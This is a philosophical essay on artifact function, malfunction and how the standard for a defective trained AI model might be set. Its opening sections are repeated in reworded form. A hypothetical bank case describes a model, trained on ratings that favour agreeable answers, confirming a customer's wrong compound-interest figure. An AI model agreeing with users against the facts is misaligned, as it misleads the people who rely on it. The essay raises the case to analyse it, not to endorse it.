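# Artifact function and the standard by which a trained AI system counts as defective

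## What does it mean to say that a made thing is defective?

An artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose, such as a kettle, a bridge or a spreadsheet program. A kettle that will not heat water is defective, but a stone that will not heat water is not, because only the kettle is supposed to heat water. Philosophers disagree about what determines what an artifact is supposed to do. Some say it is the maker's intentions, some the plans by which designers and users put a thing to work, and some the history of copying that explains why there are kettles at all. The same disagreement now applies to AI models. Nobody writes the inner workings of such a model, and the people who train it, sell it and use it may each want something different from it, so it is less obvious what would count as a defect in a model than in a kettle.

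The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry traces the standard definition of an artifact to Aristotle and breaks it into three conditions. The maker must produce the thing intentionally, which excludes the shavings from a woodcarver's knife. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick thrown to amuse a dog. And the maker must have a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when somebody tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason. All three conditions have borderline cases. People walking between a kitchen and a vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and it may be identical to one made on purpose. If someone uses a shell from the beach as a paperweight, it is unclear whether washing it first counts as modification. An artifact need not be a solid object; software, languages and musical performances are also candidates.

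The function of a thing, or of a part of it, is what it is for. A plate's proper function is to hold food, and a plate that cannot do so has something wrong with it. A plate can also sit under a potted plant, or in a stack that presses the water out of sliced tofu. These are accidental functions, which are uses people can find for a thing that are not what it is for. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, draw nearly the same contrast between design functions, which designers impose, and use functions, such as a screwdriver's when someone opens a paint can with it. Their wording assumes that designers settle what a thing is properly for, which is disputed. If the screwdriver slips off the lid, it has not failed at anything it was supposed to do.

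A thing malfunctions when its own condition keeps it from performing its proper function. A defect is a feature that makes a thing fall short of the standard for its kind, and a malfunction is one sign of a defect. A defect can exist long before any malfunction. For example, a ladder that leaves the factory with a hairline crack in one rung is already defective, though the rung may hold for years.

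### Malfunction and what resembles it

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker has given the most quotable definition of malfunction. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, presents it as a first attempt. On her account, an event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if

1. it is a failure to perform the artifact's intended function, where that function is one that it is physically possible to perform, and
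2. it occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under the conditions for which its makers designed it.

The second clause excludes failures caused by misuse or missing supplies. A car with an empty tank does not start, but nobody intended it to run without fuel. Similarly, a computer may work perfectly even if a two-year-old can't do anything useful with it. The first clause excludes things meant to do the impossible, such as the machines people built for centuries to run forever, all of which stopped. Baker accepts that such a machine has a function, as does an amulet meant to protect its wearer and harm her enemies, but she denies that either malfunctions.

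Under this definition, a thing is also not defective merely because it disappoints someone. If a kettle boils in four minutes and its owner had hoped for two, it has done what it was supposed to do, unless someone had good grounds to expect two.

Baker counts bad design among the sources of malfunction, and her example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tanks exploded on impact. Her other sources are a poor choice of material (soft metal for a key), faulty material (too much sand in the mortar of a library wall) and later damage (the punctured wing of the space shuttle Columbia). Her list includes two kinds of fault that we would naturally separate. A kettle with a loose wire departs from its design and needs a repair, whereas if the handle grows too hot to hold on every kettle built to the design, the design itself has to change. I think calling both malfunctions is defensible as an ordinary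 use of words, because the Pinto's owner had a car that failed in a way cars are not supposed to fail. But it means that a thing built exactly as designed can still malfunction, so one has to ask separately whether a faulty thing departs from its design or the design departs from its purpose.

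## What does it mean to say that a made thing is defective?

An artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose, such as a kettle, a bridge or a spreadsheet program. A kettle that will not heat water is defective, but a stone that will not heat water isn't, because only the kettle is supposed to heat water. Philosophers disagree about where this standard comes from. Some point to the maker's intentions, some to the plans by which designers and users put a thing to work, and some to the history of copying that explains why kettles exist. The same disagreement now applies to AI models. Nobody writes a model's inner workings, and the people who train, sell and use it may each want something different from it, so it is less obvious than with a kettle what would make it defective.

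The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry traces the standard definition of an artifact back to Aristotle and divides it into three conditions. The maker must produce the thing intentionally, which excludes the shavings left by a woodcarver. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick thrown to amuse a dog. The thing must also be made for a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when somebody tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason. All three conditions have borderline cases. People walking between a kitchen and a vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and it may be identical to one made on purpose. If someone washes a shell from the beach and uses it as a paperweight, it is unclear whether the washing is enough modification. Artifacts need not be solid objects, and candidates include software, languages and musical performances.

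The function of a thing, or of a part of it, is what it is for. A plate's proper function is to hold food, and a plate that cannot do so has something wrong with it. People can also use a plate under a potted plant, or as a weight for pressing water out of sliced tofu. These are accidental functions, because the plate is not for them. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, draw nearly the same contrast between design functions, which designers impose, and use functions, such as opening a paint can with a screwdriver. Their wording assumes that designers settle what a thing is properly for, which is one of the points in dispute. If the screwdriver slips off the lid, it has not failed at anything it was supposed to do.

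A thing malfunctions when it fails to perform its proper function because of its own condition. A defect is a feature that makes a thing fall short of the standard for things of its kind, and a malfunction is one sign of a defect. A thing can have a defect before it malfunctions. A ladder that leaves the factory with a hairline crack in one rung already has a defect, though the rung may hold for years.

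### Malfunction and what resembles it

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker tried to pin malfunction down in two clauses. According to Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if

1. it is a failure to perform the artifact's intended function, where that function is one that it is physically possible to perform, and
2. it occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under the conditions for which its makers designed it.

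Under the second clause, failures caused by misuse or missing supplies don't count as malfunctions. A car with an empty tank does not start, but nobody intended it to run without fuel. A computer that does nothing useful in the hands of a two-year-old may still be working properly. The first clause excludes failures to do the impossible. For centuries people built machines that were meant to run forever, and all of them failed. Baker allows that such a machine has a function, as does an amulet meant to protect its wearer and harm her enemies. She denies that either malfunctions, since nothing could do what these things are for.

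A thing can also disappoint its owner without being defective. A kettle that boils in four minutes when its owner hoped for two has done what it was supposed to do, unless boiling in two minutes was part of its function.

Bad design is harder to classify, because it is natural to contrast it with malfunction, yet Baker counts it as a source of malfunction. A kettle with a loose wire departs from its drawings and needs a repair. If a kettle's handle gets too hot to hold because it was drawn that way, every copy has the same fault and the drawings need to change. Baker's example of bad design is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tanks exploded on impact. Her other sources of malfunction are a poor choice of material (soft metal for a key), faulty material (too much sand in the mortar of a library wall) and damage (the punctured surface of the space shuttle Columbia). Her account fits ordinary speech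 well enough, but it means that a manufacturer cannot rebut a charge of malfunction by showing that the factory followed the drawings. Whether a thing follows its design and whether the design serves its purpose are separate questions.

Under Baker's definition, a thing also malfunctions only when somebody uses it. That seems wrong for a smoke alarm with a dead sensor in a house that never catches fire. Toyoshima and Jansen use Jansen's earlier distinction between *having a malfunction* and *malfunctioning*. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage, because it would not start if anyone tried. It is malfunctioning only when somebody turns the key and it fails to start. A car chained to concrete cannot move, but it has no malfunction, because no car has the function of driving while chained. Having a malfunction is close to having a defect, and the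 distinction matters for any product whose faults show up only under particular conditions.

*A new logic of technical malfunction* (Jespersen and Carrara, 2013) asks whether a corkscrew that fails to uncork bottles is still a corkscrew. The paper treats "malfunctioning" as a modifier, a word that turns one property into another. If the modifier is subsective, like "skilful" in "skilful surgeon", a malfunctioning corkscrew is still a corkscrew, just as a skilful surgeon is a surgeon. If it is privative, like "fake" in "fake banknote", the malfunctioning object is no longer a corkscrew. On both readings, it lacks the capacity to function as one.

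Toyoshima and Jansen suspect that whether a defective artifact still belongs to its kind depends largely on how one defines the kind. If a smartphone can no longer make calls but still takes photographs and sends messages, whether it is still a smartphone depends on how important calling is to the definition. Baker treats "defective" as subsective in most cases, meaning that a defective hammer is still a hammer. A hammer with a rubber head is ruined the first time it strikes a stone, but she argues that it is still a hammer, with a function it may never again carry out. She concedes that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is not a hammer.

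### The house that leaks and the house in the way

If a broken corkscrew is no longer a corkscrew, the standard for corkscrews no longer applies to it, and it is hard to see how it can be a defective corkscrew.

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 1999), the moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses a house as an illustration while trying to show that moral principles apply to human actions simply because they are actions. If a house is a habitable shelter, then a good house has the features that let it serve as one, such as sealed corners, a waterproof roof and rooms high enough to stand up in. These requirements come with being a house. Korsgaard called this an internal standard in 1999, and she and others now usually call it a constitutive standard. A great mansion that blocks the whole neighbourhood's view of the lake may be bad for the neighbourhood, but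 that does not make it a bad house. Korsgaard calls a thing defective only if it fails its internal standard, as a house with a leaking roof does.

She adds that a builder who strays too far from the standard does not end up with a house. Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, says that an object must meet the standard for its kind at least to some extent to be that kind of object. The leaking house meets the standard well enough to be a house, but a bad one.

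Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, finds this unsatisfying. If being a house is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on how well the thing shelters people, then the standard for houses applies least to the worst houses, which should be the most open to criticism. Nothing could be fully a house and also completely useless. Silverstein describes a way out, though he doesn't think Korsgaard can take it, which is to say that a house is something *for* sheltering people, whether or not it does. A house that lets in every drop of rain could then still be fully a house, and a thoroughly defective one. But what a thing is for, unlike what it does, apparently can't be determined by examining the thing alone. Silverstein suggests that the intentions of a designer or builder help to determine it.

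### Being measured and being bound

Silverstein argues at length that "the house ought to keep the rain out" only superficially resembles "the tenant ought to pay the rent". A knife made of cotton is a terrible knife because of what knives are for, but that alone gives nobody a reason to do anything. Even a professional knife-maker has no reason to prefer steel until somebody needs to cut something. Similarly, Silverstein can judge that his wife would make a terrible assassin without finding fault with her, and one can call arsenic a very good poison without recommending it.

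Not everyone accepts this. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster really ought to toast bread, and that such statements are a model for statements about what people ought to do. Baker also calls functions normative, arguing that there is normativity wherever there is room for error. Part of the dispute is about the word "normative". Silverstein is willing to let Thomson use it for toasters, provided nobody concludes that the toaster has done wrong. *Technology and Normativity* (van de Poel and Kroes 2006) treats it as an open question how far claims about malfunction connect with moral norms or with the norms of practical reason.

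To call a thing defective, we need only claim that it falls short of a standard for things of its kind. This is safer than claiming that the thing itself should have done better. A house with a damp bedroom may fall short of the standard for houses, but the house has no duty to keep the bedroom dry. The builder may have such a duty, because of a contract or because the damp will make someone ill. That duty belongs to a person and has a source other than the standard for houses. So calling an AI model defective does not imply that the model had a duty or a reason to do better. Whether a trained model could have a standard of its own, in some richer sense than a house has one, is a further question.

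### What a theory of function has to explain

A theory of function should explain what makes it true that a thing is for one job and not another. Philosophers test such theories against a few recurring kinds of cases.

A theory of function should separate proper functions from accidental ones. This is harder for artifacts than for hearts and eyes, because people use whatever is at hand, such as a plate under a potted plant. If a person's intention were enough to give a thing a function, the heel of a shoe would have hammering as a function, just as a hammer does, once someone drove a nail with it. An intention-based theory therefore needs to explain which intentions count.

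A theory of function should also allow for malfunction. If a thing's function were just what it can do at present, heating water would not be a broken kettle's function, so its failure to heat water would not count as a malfunction.

New inventions raise a different problem. The first can opener was not copied from earlier can openers, so a history of copying cannot explain why its function was to open cans. Many prototypes also do not work, so their function cannot depend on what they can currently do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these three problems as the ones that theories of artifact function must address.

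The remaining test is physical support, which the Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas emphasize. They hold that an artifact's function depends on its physical make-up as well as on what designers and users believe and do. Someone who ascribes a function to an object should have reason to think the object is physically capable of performing it. Otherwise, anyone could give a pebble the function of curing headaches by wishing it so.

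These tests conflict with one another. If a theory requires a working mechanism, the kettle with a broken heating element has no function, and neither does the prototype that never worked. If it requires no physical support, the amulet has a function that nothing could perform. Baker accepts that result about amulets, but a theory with a stricter test of physical support would rule it out.

### How a language model comes to be

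A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has nothing quite like the drawings that show what each part of a kettle is for. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. What it computes depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Engineers write the program that arranges the weights into layers and multiplies them together, but they do not choose the values. A training process sets them, starting from random numbers.

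That process needs a training objective, which is a numerical score that it changes the weights to improve. In the first stage, pretraining, the material is an enormous body of text and the objective is to predict what comes next. Suppose the text is "she put the kettle on the stove" and the model is given everything but the last word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "stove", so it is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.9. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the penalty, and nudges the weight that way. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in what a kettle is or how interest works, but a model that has picked up some of the pattern can predict text about both more easily.

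A pretrained model continues text, so if its input is a question, it may continue with more questions. To make it a helpful assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of material. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give higher scores to the sort of answer that raters like. The training process then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. When an answer can be checked automatically, as with a sum or a computer program, the reward can come from the check instead.

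The raters' preferences thus affect the weights through a score, which reflects whatever the raters happened to favour. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, training will make the system more likely to agree, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

Afterwards the developer deploys the model, or sells access to other firms that do. These firms typically write instructions that go into the model's input before every conversation, and leave the weights unchanged. Their customers then type whatever they like.

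### A wrong answer at the bank

Suppose a lab publishes a statement that its model should be accurate, then fine-tunes the model on ratings that favour agreeable answers. A bank buys access and deploys the model to explain its accounts to customers. One customer uses it partly to understand a savings account and partly for company. She writes that 1,000 euros at 5 per cent, compounded yearly, will grow to 1,110 euros in two years, and the model replies that she is right.

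She is not. After one year the account holds 1,050 euros. The second year's interest is 5 per cent of that, 52.50 euros, which makes 1,102.50. The customer expects 7.50 euros more than that.

Something has plainly gone wrong, but it is hard to describe in the everyday terms we use for faulty household objects. No part has broken: the chips did their arithmetic correctly, and the weights are the ones the lab supplied. Another copy of the model would probably give the same reply, so there is no working example to compare it with, as there is with the loose wire. A bank's customer asking about a bank account doesn't seem to be misuse either. Baker's definition requires a failure to perform the intended function, but several people had intentions here. The reply fails by the lab's published aim but may succeed by the ratings, since agreeable answers earned the high scores. The bank wanted its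 accounts explained, and one was explained wrongly. The customer wanted the right figure and a pleasant conversation, but got only the pleasant conversation. Which of these intentions, if any, did the model fail to fulfil?

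## Do a maker's intentions decide what an artifact is for?

The most familiar answer is that the maker's intentions decide what an artifact is for. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle suggests that to find out what a microwave oven is for, one need only talk to the engineers. Intentionalist theories hold that someone's intentions, usually the maker's, determine an artifact's function. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) rejects intentionalism but calls it the dominant view among philosophers of function who discuss artifacts.

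The idea that a maker's intentions decide what an artifact is for goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a natural thing has its origin in itself, while a crafted thing has its origin in the craftsperson, in the form she has in mind. A potter thinks of a jug before she makes it, and the clay gets a spout because she had one in mind. The standard definition of an artifact, which Risto Hilpinen has set out in modern form, still uses the maker's thought to distinguish the jug from a stone that happens to be hollow. Randall Dipert draws finer distinctions. In his terms, a stone that somebody picks up for hammering is an "instrument", and a stone that somebody shapes for hammering is a "tool". He reserves "artifact" for a tool that its maker also wants other people to recognize as a tool, such as a claw hammer of the standard shape.

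Karen Neander made the strongest claim for makers' intentions in 1991, when she contrasted artifacts with biological traits. Birds' wings have the function of holding birds up because, over a long time, wings that did so helped birds leave offspring with similar wings. Artifacts need no such history because a designer can choose with foresight. In Neander's view, it is enough that the designer "believes or hopes" that the artifact will have some effect and selects it for that purpose, even if the belief is false. The first hammer therefore had its function before it hit a nail.

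John Searle calls functions that depend on people's purposes agentive, and functions like the heart's non-agentive. Some agentive functions, which he calls status functions, depend little on an object's physical structure. Money has ranged from gold ingots to bitcoin, and it works because people collectively accept it as money. A hammer, by contrast, has to be hard whatever people accept. Status functions complicate the view that the maker's intentions decide what an artifact is for. If a man prints his own banknotes and sincerely intends them as currency, they are not money until other people accept them.

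### Thomasson's condition

Amie Thomasson's version, from 2003, is about what it takes to belong to an artifact kind, such as the kind *kettle*. Necessarily, a thing belongs to the kind K only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. To have that intention, the maker must

1. have a substantive concept of what Ks are,
2. share most of that concept with some group of earlier makers of Ks, if there were any, and
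3. intend to realize the concept by giving the object features relevant to being a K.

The word "product" excludes things made by accident. In Baker's example, a cosmic ray strikes a sheet of scrap metal and turns it red with white lettering, so that it looks exactly like a stop sign. It isn't a stop sign, because nobody intended to make one.

The demand for a substantive concept means that a person who has only heard the word "rheostat" cannot set out to make one, because she has to know something about what rheostats are (variable resistors that control an electric current). The second clause requires her concept to match that of earlier makers. If her private idea of a kettle is a vase with a lid, she will not produce kettles, however sincerely she uses the word. The first person to make a kettle had no earlier makers to match, so the phrase "if there were any" exempts that person from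 the requirement.

The third clause can include features other than function. Thomasson points out that armchairs and tripods get their names from their structure, and that some of the relevant features concern how people should treat a thing. A sponge and a paper towel both wipe up spills, but people rinse the sponge and throw the towel away.

Thomasson's condition requires the maker's intention to be "largely successful" because intending to make something is not enough to make it. The psychologist Paul Bloom imagines someone who pushes a little dirt into a pile and announces that it is a chair. The pile is not a chair, because almost nothing the person intended has come about. The condition still allows for defective members of a kind. A kettle with a dead heating element has the spout, the lid, the handle and most of the wiring, so its maker largely succeeded, and it is a kettle with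 a defect.

It leaves less room for complete failures. Suppose an inventor builds the first can opener and it opens no cans. If opening cans is the feature that matters most, her intention was not largely successful, and she has not made a can opener. On Neander's claim, the object still has the function of opening cans, because the inventor hoped it would open them. So a thing can apparently be for opening cans without being a can opener, and an intentionalist has to say whether its kind or its function sets the standard. If the kind does, Silverstein's complaint about very bad houses applies here too, because the worst attempts don't belong to the kind and so can't be criticized as bad members of it. The function seems the better standard, because it lets us say that the inventor's device fails at its job, which is surely what she would say herself.

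### What intentions explain well

Inventions best support the view that a maker's intentions decide what an artifact is for, and they are hard to explain with a theory based on a history of copying. If someone builds a gadget to fetch a ring out of a drain, uses it once and throws it away, the gadget was for fetching the ring, because that is what the inventor was trying to do. That would be its function even if it failed.

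Intentions also explain why idle and misused objects keep their functions. Eaton gives counterexamples to the rival idea that a thing's function is just what people regularly do with it. The fire extinguisher in her kitchen has never put out a fire. According to a survey she cites, three of every ten paper clips get lost and only one in ten ever holds papers together, yet that is still what paper clips are for. A fork she uses only to scrape burnt pans is still a fork.

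Broken artifacts are even harder to explain for a theory that bases function on actual use. Christopher Boorse accepts that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could mean, if not restoring the artifact's ability to do its job. She grants that intentionalism avoids this problem, because we can measure the artifact's performance against the purpose its maker had in mind.

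### Makers and users

On Neander's account, the shoe heel that drives in a nail gets a hammering function at once, so an intentionalist who wants to separate accidental functions from proper ones has to find a difference between the intentions themselves. The natural solution is to count only the intentions that went into making the thing. Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024), in *Artifactual Functions*, develop this idea with a lump of clay. Someone shapes and dries the clay so that it can hold liquid, and it becomes a "canonical artifact", a thing that someone intentionally produces for a purpose. If a user later decides to hold a door open with the pot, it also becomes a "usefact", even if nobody ever uses it that way. A usefact is a thing that someone merely intends to use for a purpose other than the one it was made for. A pebble that somebody picks out as a paperweight is only a usefact.

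The maker's act gives the material a new capacity, while the user's intention picks out one the object already has. The clay could not contain liquid until the potter shaped it. The finished pot, though, was solid enough to hold a door before anyone thought of using it that way, and the pebble could always have held down papers.

This test works well for most household objects, and it doesn't require identifying a special kind of intention in anyone's mind. But the can opener that never opened a can did not acquire a new capacity to open cans, so it has no function of the sort that Toyoshima and colleagues assign to canonical artifacts. They leave open the long-debated question of whether theories that treat functions as capacities can account for malfunction. An intentionalist who adopts their test gives up some of intentionalism's advantage in explaining failed inventions. To keep that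 advantage, an intentionalist could say that a thing's function depends on the purpose for which someone made it, whether or not making it gave it the capacity to serve that purpose.

Some things were not made for any purpose. Kathrin Koslicki argued in 2018 that this limits how well creators' intentions can separate artifacts from natural objects, because unintended by-products and natural objects that people put to use fit neither group. Sawdust on a workshop floor results from a carpenter's work, but the carpenter had no plans for it. If a neighbour takes it home as hamster bedding, any function it gets comes from the neighbour.

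### Makers who are many, unknown or wrong

Restricting the theory to makers also raises the question of who the maker is. Eaton notes that when one person designs a thing and another builds it, intentionalists usually mean the designer. But there may be several designers. Suppose one engineer wants a kettle that boils fast and another wants one that is cheap to run, and they agree on the drawings but not on which aim takes priority. An intentionalist can reply that their shared aim of boiling water is enough to make the thing a kettle. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a slow kettle of this design is defective, and the reply gets weaker the less the makers' aims overlap. An AI developer that publishes one aim and trains for another is a harder case, even if we treat the whole company as a single maker.

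An artifact's function could depend on its maker's intentions even if nobody can discover what they were. Eaton imagines a Martian archaeologist who arrives after an explosion has wiped out life on Earth and finds two virtually identical objects in places far apart. Using chemical analysis and microscopes, she can work out that they are not trousers or tyres, but not what they are. If function depends on what long-dead people had in mind, she may never find out what the objects are for, but this limit on her knowledge would not show that the makers' intentions were irrelevant. Eaton separates the claim that intentions *make* functions from the claim that they are a good way to discover them. She partly accepts the second, since makers usually know why a type of thing is worth producing.

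Her stronger examples are of makers who were wrong about how their inventions would be used. When Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, he thought of it as a machine for dictation, recording the last words of the dying, talking clocks and several other things, with music "almost as an afterthought". He was still resisting music a decade later, as he entered the phonograph business. Some materials were discovered by accident, such as Teflon, which came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye, which came from a failed attempt to treat malaria.

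An intentionalist has fair replies to both. The chemists did not intend to make Teflon, but somebody noticed what it could do and decided to make more of it for that purpose, which is a selection in Neander's sense. Later manufacturers built phonographs to play music, so those machines got their function from their own makers. On this view, only Edison's earliest machines were mainly for dictation, which doesn't seem absurd.

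Objects that outlive their makers' purposes are harder for intentionalists to explain. The cigarette-lighter socket in cars, another of Eaton's examples, now serves mainly as a power outlet. New sockets pose no problem, because carmakers now treat the lighter as an optional extra. But if the socket in a forty-year-old car can no longer heat a lighter, a strict intentionalist must call it defective, even if it has charged phones for the last twenty years and still does so perfectly well. The owner would probably be surprised by that verdict, and Daniel Dennett would side with the owner. He calls the inventor "just another user" and holds that once other people find better uses for a thing, the inventor's intention is only of historical interest.

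The intentionalist could say that long and settled use amounts to remaking the object. That would give the right answer about the socket, but it would make function depend on users as well as makers, and we would need to know how much use is enough. If Eaton is right, one person's habit of scraping pans with a fork is not. Houkes and Vermaas build a theory around the relation between designing and using, and part of its appeal is that this question is central to it.

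### Does the purpose get into the object?

Eaton's most general objection is that a maker's intentions are part of her psychology, and it would take "magic or something like it" to put them in a lump of metal. So even if the maker's purpose is a good standard, Eaton argues, intentionalists do not explain how the object comes to be subject to it.

This argument is weaker than Eaton's examples. An object can have a property because of its relation to something else, without anything being put into it. A painting is a forgery because of who painted it and what they intended, and even the most careful analysis of the canvas might not reveal this. Searle's example of money is similar. Eaton's own theory also needs relational functions. On her view, a type of thing has the function for which people or nature selected earlier examples, and a new fork contains neither that selection nor its designer's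 wishes.

She could answer that a history of selection explains why the fork exists and has tines, in terms a natural scientist would accept. But the designer's intention is also a cause of the fork's existence and shape. If explaining the object is what counts, intentions qualify, at least when they guide the making. The more serious disagreement is over whether a single intention is enough to give an artifact its function or matters only as part of a longer history.

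### How people classify artifacts

Intending to make a chair is not quite the same as intending to make something to sit on. Hilary Kornblith wrote in 1980 that, for the most part, two artifacts belong to the same kind because they perform the same function. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, denies that this holds in general, or even that every artifact has a function. An artist working alone may make a work that she intends to have no function. If so, someone can intend to make a certain kind of thing without intending it to do anything. Psychologists have encountered the same distinction while studying how people name things.

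Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether an object's function determines which category it belongs to. They wrote descriptions of objects from 12 familiar categories, and in their first experiment 40 people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Some objects had their usual function but a strange appearance. One was worn over a shirt to warm the arms and upper body, like a sweater, but it was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. The average rating was 6.58 for normal objects and 4.35 for the strange ones. Five of the 12 strange objects were rated below the midpoint, so having the usual function was not always enough for people to judge that an object belonged to its category.

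The second experiment reversed the design. Fifty-six people read about objects that looked normal but differed in function, such as a wedge-shaped thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, built to hold dangerous criminals offshore. Ratings fell as the function moved further from the usual one, from 6.54 for the usual function to 5.17, 4.67 and then 4.14 for objects described as unable to serve the usual function at all. Even in that last group, 7 of the 12 objects scored above the midpoint, so the usual function did not seem to be necessary either.

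In a 1992 study, Malt and Johnson described a spherical rubber object, hitched to a team of dolphins and fitted with a suction cup to keep it in place. Its manufacturer made and sold it to carry people over water. Participants knew this but did not accept it as a boat.

Bloom's 1996 theory can explain these results while still relying on makers' intentions. He holds that a thing is a chair if somebody intended to make a chair and succeeded, and that people infer this intention from clues such as how the thing looks and what it does. A wedge-shaped vessel with a sail looks so much like a boat that somebody probably meant it to be one, even if no passengers may board, whereas something that dolphins tow probably wasn't meant to be a boat. Bloom thinks the relevant intention is not to provide a seat for one person, because that would not distinguish chairs from stools. Somebody could also make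 a chair for a museum and never want anyone to sit on it.

Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, instead treat intended function as the essence of an artifact, because it explains the object's shape and material and what else people can do with it. They suggest that participants rejected the dolphin-drawn boat because they did not believe anyone would design a boat that way when better designs exist.

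That reply is plausible but convenient. If we assume that participants who go against the stated purpose disbelieved it, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory. An experimenter would need to check separately what participants believed about the maker. Bloom's version more easily explains Malt and Johnson's second experiment, where people often kept the name although they knew that the object was for something else.

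### The maker's purpose against current use

Other experiments tested whether people classify an object by its maker's purpose or by a later user's. Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked about objects made for one purpose and now used for another. For example, participants had to say whether an object made for making tea but now used for watering flowers was a teapot or a watering can. Adults went by the original purpose about 80 per cent of the time.

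But "What is it?" and "What is it for?" may have different answers, and the second is closer to the philosophers' question. *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts* (Defeyter, Hearing and German, 2009) asked the two questions separately, with 40 adults and 80 children in each of two experiments. Participants saw drawings of four unfamiliar objects. In one story, Jack made the object for catching goldfish, but either Sally or everyone now used it for carrying bottles, and it was really good for both. Participants then chose either between the two functions or between the names "fish catcher" and "bottle carrier". The table gives the average number of choices, out of four, that matched the maker's purpose, where guessing would give 2.

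| | What is it for? (one user) | What is it for? (everyone) | What is it? (one user) | What is it? (everyone) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Adults sided with Jack, the object's maker, about three times in four, both when naming the object and when saying what it was for. It made little difference whether one person or everyone had taken up the new use. Four- and six-year-olds sided with him only when naming the object, and only if just one person had taken up the new use. When saying what the object was for, they gave the maker no special weight.

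The adults in these studies were mostly students in rich countries, who live among mass-produced goods. Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Artifacts and Original Intent*, therefore compared British students with the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who hunt and grow their own food. In one story, a man makes something out of string to catch fish, the river carries it off, and another man hangs it between two trees and rests in it from then on. In a second version, the finder's whole community customarily rests in such things. Participants had to say whether the object was a fishing net or a hammock. In both versions, both groups tended to call it a fishing net, as its maker intended.

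### From judgments to functions

These results are evidence about people's concepts, and they bear on function only with further argument. We would learn little about gold from a survey of what people call gold, since its chemistry doesn't depend on anyone's concept of it. But if Thomasson is right that makers' concepts help constitute artifact kinds, then finding out what people mean by "boat" is part of finding out what boats are. Even then, the relevant concepts are those of boatbuilders, whom Malt and Johnson did not recruit.

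Defeyter and colleagues' stories give some support for intentions in particular. As far as participants knew, nobody had made or copied fish catchers before Jack. They had only his purpose to weigh against everybody's practice, and most adult answers favoured his purpose. A theory that gives his purpose no weight has to explain this result.

A forced choice doesn't show why people chose their answer. Someone who answers "teapot" may think that the maker's purpose settles the question, or may only be guessing that something made for tea works better for tea. Barrett and colleagues make a similar complaint about Matan and Carey's very short stories, and Defeyter and colleagues partly addressed this by telling participants that the object was good for both uses. Barrett and colleagues also list changes that might shift people's answers, such as a long gap between an object's making and its new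 use, or an object that was always bad at what its maker wanted it to do. They cite Bloom's observation that a house can become a church because of what its later users intend.

A majority also can't settle what makes a function the right one. About a quarter of the adult answers in Defeyter and colleagues' study favored the users' purpose, and Dennett could say that those answers were correct. The stories also gave each object one maker with one clearly stated purpose, so these experiments don't show what people would say when several makers want different things, or when one maker says one thing and builds another.

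## How do design and use together give a physical object its function?

A lighter socket that has charged phones for twenty years is defective if only the maker's purpose counts, but if every user's purpose counts, one person's habit can turn a fork into a pan scraper. Both results come from treating makers and users separately, although in practice they depend on each other. People design things for somebody to use, and users mostly learn from designers what to do with them. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) set out a research programme on this relation for a group of Dutch philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They complained that philosophers almost always analysed function in biology, even though those philosophers admitted that the idea came from designed objects. Kroes and Meijers could not find a good account of function in designed objects,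 although one would expect it to exist already.

### One object, two descriptions

Kroes and Meijers begin with two ways of describing the world. A physical description covers objects and their causal effects on each other, while an intentional one covers agents who act on their beliefs and purposes. A full description of a kettle needs both. A physicist could record its mass, its shape and the resistance of its heating element without mentioning that it is for boiling water, or that it does so badly. A description of its purpose alone would leave out the physical structure that lets it hold water and survive the heat. A technical artifact, which they define as a thing that engineers design, therefore has a dual nature, because it is a physical structure and also has a function that involves people's purposes.

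Peter Kroes argued in 1998 that nobody could work out an object's function from a description of its structure, or its structure from a description of its function. De Ridder (2006) retells the argument in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*. A clock is anything that keeps time, so the word "clock" doesn't tell us whether there are springs or a quartz crystal inside. Someone who had never come across a pencil could examine one and discover that it leaves marks on paper, but not that it is for writing. Kroes's main example is the Newcomen steam engine. Steam fills a cylinder, cold water condenses it, and atmospheric pressure pushes a piston into the partial vacuum, which moves a great beam. We can conclude from this explanation that the engine is able to drive a water pump, but not that driving pumps was its function.

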